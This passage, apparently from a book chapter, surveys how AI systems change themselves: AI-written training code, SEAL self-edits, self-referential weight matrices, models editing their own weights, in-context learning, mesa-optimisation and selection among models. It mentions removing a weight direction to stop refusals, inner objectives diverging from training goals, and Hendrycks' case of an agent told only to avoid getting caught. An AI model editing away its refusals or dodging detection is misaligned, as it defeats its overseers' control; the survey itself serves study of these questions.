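This is still not evolutionary search as earlier chapters have used the term, because ELITE does not keep a set of candidates from one generation to the next or use a measure of performance to choose which candidate to vary. The checks only establish that a copy works at all. The seven copies are more like drafts, which the model reads before writing the version it will keep, much as a human programmer might try seven repairs on separate branches and then combine the best ideas.

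A stricter rule could also forbid comparing several copies of an agent. The reduced versions of the method suggest roughly how much less an agent would improve under that rule. The full method raised the average over the three benchmarks by 13.4 points. Writing all seven ideas as one edit, with no separate copies, raised it by 9.4 points. Making one proposal and one copy per generation raised it by 7.2 points, all from SWE-bench Pro. Each reduced version was run only once and used less computation, so the exact differences mean little. Still, the version that made one edit at a time, with no population and no test scores, substantially improved its results on that benchmark.

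The language model's knowledge of human code replaces the missing scores, because it includes what a command tool should report and which kinds of design tend to fail.

### Models that write training code

All the agents described so far kept their language model frozen. The deepest changes to AI systems, those to the architecture, the training procedure and the measure of error, come from ordinary engineering, where AI models now write much of the code. Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers the company's code in general, some of which trains and tests later versions of Claude.

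This route doesn't need evolutionary search. An engineer or a model proposes a change, someone reviews it, a small training run shows whether it helps, and the team keeps it or drops it. Like the agents above, this process relies on tests, a reader's judgement and occasionally a proof. It can also change parts that a scaffold-editing agent can't, because a new training procedure can alter everything the next model learns.

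Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and they measure how much of the code Claude writes, not how many of the decisions it makes. If researchers choose ten experiments and Claude writes all the code for them, Claude's share of the code is 100%, even though people decided what to try. People also set the goals, allocate the computers, interpret the results and decide whether to train and release a new model. Much of the merged code may be routine work that has little effect on what the next model can do.

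As with gradient descent, whether this counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Anthropic's documentation for two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, refers to the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. When Claude edits training code, the edit affects a successor and leaves the weights of the model writing the code unchanged, so that model is not literally accelerating its own development. The company and its models together do modify themselves, but people direct the process, so this is only partly self-modification by an AI system.

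The size of the human role depends on what people do. An engineer who reads an edit, understands it and could refuse it is directing the change, while one who approves a thousand edits a day because the tests pass contributes much less. If a model also chose the experiments and had permission to start the training runs, people would only set the original goal. Reducing the human role in these ways would not require a genetic algorithm.

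## How far can a system change itself through its weights alone?

Suppose the architecture, the training program and the scaffold are fixed, and only the weights can change. How much of that change is the system's own doing depends on who chooses the training data and who sets the rule that turns data into new weights. θ again stands for the weights, D for the data, x for an input that arrives while the system runs, and U for the update rule. A subscript θ marks anything that depends on the current weights.

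| Who decides | New weights |
|---|---|
| People choose the data and the rule | U(θ, D) |
| The system chooses the data, and people choose the rule | U(θ, D_θ) |
| The system's weights also determine how the rule works | U_θ(θ, x) |

When people choose both, this is ordinary training. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes both before and after training. Training can turn those weights from random numbers into a working chat assistant, within the limits that a fixed architecture sets on what any weights can compute. But the network doesn't control the process, so, taken alone, it does not modify itself.

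### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a language model choose the data. Their method, SEAL, trains the model to write "self-edits", which contain training text or settings for the training program. To learn the facts in a passage, it works like this:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit, here a list of statements that follow from the passage.
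2. A fixed fine-tuning program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit by gradient descent.
3. The program asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. Another model marks the answers.
4. The program repeats this for five self-edits per passage and keeps the one whose copy scored best.
5. It trains the original model to write self-edits like the winners, then moves on to new passages.

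The last two steps are a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues also tried PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

The fine-tuning program changes each large matrix of weights by adding the product of two thin matrices. If the large matrix is 4,000 by 4,000 and the thin ones are 32 numbers wide, the program adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million separate weights. This limits each update, though a long series of updates could add up to any change in the matrix.

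They tested Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned all 200 in a single training run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
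| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage barely helped, but training on statements the model wrote itself improved its results. Two rounds of reinforcement learning made those statements as useful as ones written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Their lead over GPT-4.1's statements in the single-passage test is only about seven questions, so the rise from 39.7% to 47.0% with reinforcement learning is the firmer result.

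In their other experiment, the self-edit contained training settings for puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A 1-billion-weight model chose whether to train on rotated, resized or otherwise altered copies of the examples, along with the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which part of the text counted towards the error. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, it wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the puzzles without a weight update.

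Zweiger and colleagues picked only puzzles that good settings could solve, so settings chosen by people solved all eight. The 72.5% therefore measures how well the model learned to choose settings, not how well it would do on ARC as a whole.

### Forgetting and cost

When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. This is probably because each update changed weights that earlier facts also relied on. Lack of space is an unlikely cause, since a few passages of text are tiny compared with 14 gigabytes of weights. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained the model to retain old material, but its performance did not collapse over several updates.

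The method is also slow, because scoring one self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits each and three repeats requires 750 trials, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

SEAL also needs people to supply questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. The method could then use unlabelled text, but the model would control part of the evaluation criterion.

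One participant in the LessWrong exchange about gradient descent allowed that "self-modification" might describe a system that learned when to train itself and on which data. SEAL has learned to choose the data, but the outside program still controls when it trains. Zweiger and colleagues imagine later models that also choose when to train, perhaps in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

### Can the model choose more, and for longer?

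In SEAL's fact-learning experiment, people wrote the prompt that asks for implications of the passage. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model with 8 billion weights write its own prompts and choose the main training settings. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst prompts so far.

With the archive, accuracy peaked at 45.1%. That beat the "implications" prompt but not the best human-written prompt, which asked the model to rewrite the passage in different ways and reached 50.3%. The model's instructions soon became similar, with or without the archive. The archive sometimes sped this up, presumably because the model imitated the examples it saw. Giving the model more freedom widened the range of possible updates but did not make the best ones easy to find.

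In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), three separate lines of a 4-billion-weight model trained over several generations, using only tasks that their own models had written. A program interpreter supplied the correct answers. On 889 exam questions that the starting model always failed, the three lines correctly answered an average of 34 after one generation, 57 after two and 70 after three.

The gains came with growing losses. Between the first and second generations, the three lines together gained 95 correct answers and lost 26. Between the second and third, they gained 103 and lost 66. If losses kept rising like this, progress would soon stop. Such gains can also easily mislead, since most of the apparent improvement in an earlier version of the experiment came from getting used to the test format.

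### An update rule stored in the weights

SEAL's model chooses what it learns from, but gradient descent still determines how each weight changes. Schmidhuber proposed having a network control those changes too. In 1991 he described a network that writes the weights of a second network as it runs, and in 1993 one that rewrites its own weights.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version. One matrix of weights, W, processes each input x and also works out its own next change:

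y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

v_old = W φ(k) and v_new = W φ(q)

W_next = W + σ(β) (v_new − v_old) ⊗ φ(k)

Here y is the ordinary output. The key k sets where in the matrix to write, the query q sets where to fetch the new content, and β sets how strongly to write. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ turns β into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other to give a table the size of W.

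Suppose a matrix has two columns, with φ(k) very close to (1, 0) and φ(q) very close to (0, 1). Then v_old is the first column and v_new is the second. If σ(β) is 0.5, the first column moves halfway towards the second, so a row containing 2 and 6 becomes 4 and 6. The first column also helps to produce k, q and β for the next input, so the update changes both what the matrix computes and how it will change next time.

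Gradient descent trains only the starting values of the weight matrix W. These values have to contain a good method of self-modification, which *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) calls the "seed self-modification algorithm". After training, W keeps changing with every input, but the few lines of code that carry out the equations stay the same, so a ban on rewriting code would not affect these changes.

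Irie and colleagues compared the self-referential network with DeltaNet, which writes to a matrix by a similar formula but uses separate, fixed weights to decide what to write. Both sorted images into five classes after seeing a few examples of each. Given five examples per class, DeltaNet classified 62.7% of photographs correctly and the self-referential network 61.4%. When the images switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through, the self-referential network did better on the photographs, 53.3% against 50.4%. An adjustable rule ought to help when the task changes, but a lead of three points on small image tests is modest evidence that it does.

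### Networks that update while they run

A network's weights can change during use without the network controlling how they change. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on data made from the input it has just received, such as rotated copies of an ARC puzzle's examples. The model then answers, and the program normally discards the change. SEAL's second step is a round of test-time training. If people wrote the whole training procedure, the model has no more control over its weights than it had in ordinary training.

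Nested Learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, makes such updates part of the architecture. A standard transformer's attention layers hold the current text only until it ends, while its other weights never change after training. Hope, the network built on Nested Learning, fills the gap between these extremes with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. In the simplest form, each block adds up the gradients since its last update and applies them all at once.

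In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) added periods in which the network takes in no new data. In the first stage, before a fast block overwrites what it holds, the slower block switches on a small set of new weights. The program trains only these weights, to keep the network behaving as it did before the overwrite. In the second stage, called dreaming, the network generates its own training data using a modified version of SEAL.

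This is the strongest direct successor to SEAL on SEAL's own tests, though its leads are small. It scored 48.9% against SEAL's 46.7% for single passages, 46.2% against 43.2% for 200 passages, and 80% against 72.5% on the puzzles, where the test again used only eight puzzles. Most of the gain still came from dreaming, the part inherited from SEAL. Without it, the single-passage score fell to 35.7%.

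The first stage matters more for forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' earlier training. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains when it had to learn both languages. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

### Editing weights without an optimiser

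In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model update its own weights without gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or examine its internal activity. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

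In one session, the model noticed that most of its failures were answers that never ended. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction u along which they differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of an early layer:

W_next = W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

Accuracy on 490 new problems rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later series of eight sessions, the software also tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew from five sessions and submitted three edits, the best of which raised accuracy to 63.8%. That edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer that used that setting.

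Most of the gain coincided with fewer answers reaching the length limit. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times. The edit seems to have improved the model's ability to end its answers more than its ability to do mathematics.

Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights. No edited model went on to edit itself, so the result doesn't show improvements building on each other. If three edits all beat the original, their accuracies would be in rising order one time in six by chance.

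Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each model had only one session, so it is hard to say how sharply the ability depends on size.

The 27-billion-parameter model also partly repaired a copy of itself in which noise had replaced eight rows of one matrix. The copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. The model found the damaged matrix but also altered 19 healthy ones. Its change to the damaged matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%. The experiment didn't test whether a damaged system could repair itself, because the model making the repair was undamaged.

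### What weight changes cannot reach

All these methods leave some parts of the system outside its control.

| Method | What the system determines | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing directly | Data, update rule, architecture, number of weights |
| SEAL | Training text or a few settings | Fine-tuning program, test questions, architecture, number of weights |
| Self-referential matrix | Where, what and how strongly to write | Form of the equations, size of the matrix, method of training its starting values |
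| Hope with sleep | Its own synthetic training data | Update schedule, reward, maximum number of weights |
| Direct editing | New values for most weights | Shape of every matrix, a few protected layers, practice problems |

Changing weights can effectively remove a component, because a layer whose output weights are all zero contributes nothing, but it can't add a layer that the code doesn't provide for. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, a blog post by one of SEAL's developers, describes this as the main missing capability. Its goal is a model that can grow and change its structure as well as its weights, like a script that rewrites its own source file after each run.

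Behrouz and colleagues' network appears to grow, but they suggest building it with the extra weights already in place and switched off, so people still choose its final size. This limit is real, but it would have little effect if the designer set aside a very large reserve of weights.

A self-referential matrix also cannot modify the outer training rule, but this restricts it less than it might seem. Once training has set its starting values, the matrix can keep changing without gradient descent.

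### Skills, goals and the reading of later data

Even when the other parts of a system are fixed, changing its weights can change its skills and goals, which are probably what a designer cares about most. Every experiment here shows skills changing. Goals, in the sense of the outcomes a system's behaviour favours, can change too. For example, an agent's fixed code might score each plan as w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety and pick the plan with the higher score. Suppose plan A has speed 9 and safety 2, and plan B has speed 5 and safety 8. With weights of 1 and 0.2, A wins by 9.4 to 6.6. With weights of 0.5 and 1, B wins by 10.5 to 6.5.

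Real models are less tidy, but their behaviour can shift just as easily. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the weights of chat models made them largely stop refusing harmful requests. Fan and colleagues note that their model made several edits of this kind to its own weights, although it did so to make its answers end. They measured accuracy, not goals, so their experiment doesn't show a model changing what it aims for.

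Weight changes also affect what the system will learn from new data. As SEAL's reinforcement learning went on, the model tended to write more detailed self-edits, so it would have turned the same passage into different training data in a later round. In Koch's terms, this is a structural change if the fine-tuning program counts as part of the system, because it alters part of the mechanism that makes further changes.

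The same could happen with content as well as style. Suppose a model has learned that a certain newspaper is satirical. When it reads an article from that paper, it might write "the article jokes that the mayor resigned", where an earlier version would have written "the mayor resigned". The fine-tuning program would treat both sentences the same way, but the two versions would end up with different beliefs about the mayor.

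## What can a system still learn when its code and weights are frozen?

A model whose code and weights are frozen can still get better at a task. Each input changes its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and these can store information from earlier inputs. How well the model uses that information depends on a procedure stored in its weights, and training can produce a learning procedure there without anyone writing it.

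### A network that learned how to learn

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machine arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. To do well, the player must try the arms and then favour the better one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed problems of 100 pulls each. On every pull, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward, and a program reset the activations before each new problem.

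The network then worked through 300 new problems with its weights frozen. It still chose the better arm more often as rewards came in. A version without the reward input did no better than chance, so the network must have been learning from the rewards.

To learn which of two arms, A or B, pays out more often, a frozen system has to track the odds in its activations. Suppose one arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each win on A or loss on B triples the odds that A is the better arm, and each loss on A or win on B divides them by three.

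| Pull | Choice | Reward | Odds that A is better | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 to 27 | 4% |

This example shows how an ideal player would play, not recorded play from a network. But a network with fixed weights could play the same way if its activations kept a running count of the evidence. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network of this type mimics the ideal player if its training fully succeeds. On problems with linked arms like these, Wang and colleagues' networks came close to the Gittins index, a very strong human-designed method. When the arms were independent, the networks beat two other standard methods but not the Gittins index.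 These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so they show what training can achieve rather than its typical outcome.

The learned procedure can differ greatly from the algorithm that produced it. In another task, ten arms had fixed payouts: nine paid 1 and one, the target, paid 5. An eleventh arm paid less than the target, but its payout identified the target, so 0.7 meant arm 7. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the target four times. When the target is arm 7, this earns 20.7, compared with an average of 11 over five pulls for trying the ten arms one by one until the target turns up. The training algorithm needed thousands of problems to produce this strategy, but the trained network adapted to each new problem after one reward.

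The procedure was also tailored to the problems used in training. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones because they had learned to rely on a link that was now missing. Training did not always produce a good procedure. In a harder task with images, only 43% of training runs reached top performance, even with the best settings and the better of two designs.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained similar networks on problems with up to 50 arms. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network's average total reward was 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it was only 438.9, against 463.7. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's results. The weights could therefore encode a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

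Both teams wanted a network to develop a learning procedure that they had not written. They supplied the reward as an input and trained on many related problems, using gradients throughout, with no evolutionary search or code edits. The frozen network learned in its working context, so by the standard of Ren and colleagues it did not modify itself.

### Learning from a prompt

Language models do something similar without being built for it. Their developers train them mainly to predict the next word, yet a frozen model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020.

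Some of what looks like learning from a prompt is only recognition of the task. A model that completes "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" with "maison" had already learned French in training and only had to identify the task. Examples that contradict earlier training are a better test. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the prompt swapped the usual labels, as if positive reviews were "negative". Small models kept to the usual meanings, while larger ones could follow the new labels if given enough examples.

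### How attention can perform a step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights with which a single attention layer learns from examples in its input. They used linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns match scores into proportions adding up to 1.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the task is to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent could fit the rule y = wx by starting with w = 0 and taking one step to reduce the average squared error. With step size η, this gives

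w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the examples. The prediction for the new x is then

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention layer can calculate the right-hand side directly. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ, weights the corresponding yᵢ by the result, and adds up the weighted values. The factor η/N is part of the layer's fixed weights.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3, and η = 0.4, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, which predicts 6. The attention layer computes match scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It multiplies them by 2 and 4, adds the results to get 30, and multiplies by 0.2, which also gives 6. The network's output is the same as if it had learned w = 2, but it never stored that number and its weights didn't change. More layers can perform more steps of gradient descent.

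The same paper tested whether training finds such weights. After training on random problems of this kind, with ten inputs instead of one, a single layer's weights nearly matched the constructed ones except in scale. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer that worked just as well. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser with ordinary softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that their findings covered small transformers and simple problems, and that gradient descent might be one of many mechanisms.

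### Do language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the results are weak evidence about real language models. The small transformers were trained only on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. The factor η/N also has to change with the number of examples, and nobody had explained how fixed weights could produce that change.

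If the construction were applied to LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices would be zero. The model's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because the construction fixes only certain products of matrices, and two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros.

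The effect of example order is a more telling comparison. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's answers changed when eight examples were reordered. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time does depend on order. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports that the construction works this way when each position can see only earlier ones, as in most language models, and that it may then never reach the best solution. The survey still calls the mechanism an open question.

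Recent experiments point to several mechanisms by which a model can learn from its input while its weights are frozen. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of K tables, which gave the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. When K was small, the network memorised the tables and used the sequence to identify which one applied, but it failed on sequences from new tables.

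When K was large, the network developed an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and uses what came next to predict the next symbol. In the sequence A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the circuit predicts B with probability 2/3. This works for tables the network has never seen. For intermediate values of K, the network first learned to handle new tables, then went back to memorising with more training. Stopping training at a different time would therefore produce a different kind of learner from the same data and code.

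Counting what followed a symbol does not look like gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of it. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and Dutta (2025) studied the Pythia language models, including copies saved at different stages of training. They concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that experiments in this area often contradict each other because small differences in settings change the results.

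It is well established that language models learn in context, whatever the mechanism. The claim that they do so by gradient descent remains unproven.

### Are the weights really frozen?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block is the same as that of a small change to its weights. Suppose an attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 4. The result with the context is 12. Removing the context and changing the weight to 6 also gives 12. For whole matrices, the smallest change that works is

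ΔW = (W δA) Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

where W is the weight matrix that follows the attention layer, A is the layer's output without the context, and δA is the difference the context makes. Aᵀ is A written as a row, and ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

Dherin and colleagues stress that no computer carries out this change. It also differs for each word that the block processes, and the proof holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They also describe a matching sequence of gradient steps, but concede that any series of additions can take that form. The theorem therefore isn't evidence of learning. It does show why behaviour can still change when the weights are frozen, since any effect a context has on such a block could also have been produced by editing the weights, at least for that input. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*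 (2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work.

Some current models come closer to actually changing their weights. In the Qwen3.5 series, three of every four blocks use a form of linear attention that keeps a matrix and rewrites it with every token, by a rule like the DeltaNet's in the previous chapter. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) applied a small gradient step to several models after every 128 tokens of a book. Prediction error fell by 5% to 8% in models with ordinary attention, but by less than 1% in models with the rewritable matrix. Saka attributes the smaller gain to the matrix already doing the work of the gradient steps. A developer can truthfully call such a model frozen because its weight file stays the same, even though a matrix inside the model changes thousands of times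 during one document.

Saka also compared keeping facts in a model's prompt with training them into its weights. With the facts in the prompt, the model recalled 80% of them. After gradient steps on the same sentences, with the prompt removed, it recalled 30% when asked in a chat format, and its score on school mathematics fell by 36 to 38 points. Training the model to behave as if a conclusion were in its prompt worked much better and didn't harm its mathematics. Plain gradient steps are therefore a weak baseline, but a model with frozen weights is not necessarily the worse learner.

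*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds, however, that in-context learning falls further behind an ideal learner as it is given more examples.

### Learned learners and learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, introduced the term mesa-optimisation for what happens when an outer optimiser, such as gradient descent, produces a model that is itself an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The worry is that the inner objective may differ from the outer one. If a green light accompanied every reward during training, the model might end up searching for plans that lead to green lights.

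A learned learner is a model that improves with experience, using a procedure it acquired in training. It need not be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, because it can learn without searching through plans. For example, a bandit player can learn by keeping a count and pulling the arm with more evidence in its favour. Conversely, a chess network could search for good moves without learning anything from one game to the next.

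Researchers have observed learned learners many times, in recurrent networks, small transformers and language models. There is less evidence for learned optimisers. von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers because each layer reduces a squared error. But each layer only applies a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives, and the network doesn't represent the error as a quantity, so the label fits only a loose reading of the definition.

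In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the network's choices looked like those of a player planning ahead with a model of the game, though the training algorithm did no planning. They cautioned that the pattern had other explanations. Studies that look inside networks provide better evidence. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans in the activations of a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and could change the network's moves by altering those plans. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often settles on a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Both results suggest that training can produce planning, but neither study identified an explicit objective that the model uses to score its plans, which is the part of the definition that matters most for safety.

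### Can a memory file hold programs?

Activations disappear when the task ends, but an agent that can write to a file can keep what it has learned. One LessWrong commenter had claimed that a system without code rewriting could use its memory to store and run programs. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans tested a version of this in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a frozen language model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory and ran the following loop:

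1. A short program looks up which prompt comes next, fetches it from memory, and fills in any stored values it refers to.
2. The language model answers the prompt.
3. The program finds statements in the answer that assign a value to a name, and writes them to memory.
4. The loop repeats until the answer says to stop.

With suitable prompts, this arrangement simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The model applied the machine's table, for example by answering that in a given state, after reading a 1, the machine should write 0, move left and enter another state. Since 15 states and two symbols allow only 30 combinations, Schuurmans could check the model's answer to each. The loop can carry out any computation if the memory can grow as needed and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Unlike the agents in Qiao and colleagues' theorem, this one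 used a model already trained for other purposes.

The commenter was therefore right that a memory can serve as a program store. If someone writes a different program on the simulated tape, the system does something different, with the same weights, prompts and loop. But the experiment gives no evidence that a model with a notes file would start to fill it with programs and run them by itself. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and people had designed the Turing machine. A table with 30 rows could replace the language model, and the system would still be universal.

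The hyperagent that wrote itself a memory file is only partial evidence, because its instructions told it to modify any part of its code. But language models do shorten the step from notes to programs more than the commenter could have known, because they write code fluently and can follow instructions in a note without a separate interpreter.

### How much do notes and skill libraries help?

When designers ask an agent to keep notes or programs, the gains can be large. Voyager, introduced in 2023 by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, is an agent that plays Minecraft with GPT-4 as its frozen model. When its code works, such as a routine for mining iron, Voyager saves it with a description. For a new task, it retrieves the routines whose descriptions fit best and can call them from new code, so complex skills build on simple ones.

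Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracts reusable routines from an agent's past work on websites and adds them to later prompts. Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) has a model keep a short file of strategies and code as it works through a series of problems. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.

| System and task | Frozen model | Without stored memory | With stored memory |
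|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, rounds of prompting to craft a diamond pickaxe in a new world | GPT-4 | 36 | 19 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, web tasks completed | GPT-4 | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10% | 99% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, 2024 AIME mathematics exam | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 50% |

The Game of 24 result is the clearest case of a memory being used to store a program. GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries the possible combinations, saved it, and reused it on the remaining puzzles. That one program explains most of the jump, so the figure shouldn't be taken as typical. The AIME result is closer to ordinary learning, but the exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is about eight questions. The web-task result compares the agent with the best similar agent that lacked the memory, and the two may have differed in other ways.

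All these models are now old. Newer models may gain less from notes because they can already do what the notes describe, or more because they write better notes. In the 2025 study, smaller models benefited little from their own cheatsheets because they seldom produced solutions worth saving.

Stored experience can also do harm. Zidi Xiong and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents tend to imitate the records they retrieve, so a mistake in one record can reappear in later tasks and be saved to memory again. Resetting the model wouldn't remove the mistake, because it is stored in the memory file.

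The same is true of skills. Voyager's developers gave its skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all four of their test tasks in a new world. With the library, AutoGPT completed some of them. Neither agent's weights had changed. Voyager's skills were stored as programs in a folder that anyone could copy, read or delete.

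## Does selection continue when no evolutionary algorithm is used?

People decide whether to copy a skill library like Voyager's, which chatbot to pay for, and which model to build their next product on. Each choice favours some AI systems over others, even if none of them contains a genetic algorithm.

Selection among AI systems does not require an evolutionary algorithm. Suppose a company trains three models by gradient descent, releases the one that does best in trials, and discards the other two. Customers then prefer it to a rival's model, and other firms build on it. None of these models bred variants of itself, but selection has still changed which models are in use. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel gives the example of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Downloads of language models there range from none to millions, and developers choose models by qualities such as size,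 speed and benchmark results.

### Do AI models meet the conditions for natural selection?

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA. Individuals must vary, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit their parents' fitness.

AI models clearly vary and differ in success, but inheritance is less straightforward. A copy of a weight file is exact, and a fine-tuned copy usually keeps most of the original's abilities. A model trained from scratch inherits no weights, but its developers often reuse the code, data and methods behind an earlier model, so some traits carry over.

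Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development will meet these conditions and that competition will favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Competition also gives companies a reason to spend less on supervision. Selection can lead animals to help relatives or trade favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either tendency would restrain AI systems far more capable than people, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*.

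Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they call these a minimal definition. Sheep breeding satisfies them too and has produced docile animals. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, variation is mostly small and undirected, and offspring inherit traits only from their parents. AI companies borrow ideas from one another, replace whole designs at once, and choose changes because they expect them to work. As intelligent planning directs more of the changes, there is less reason to expect the traits that blind selection produces.

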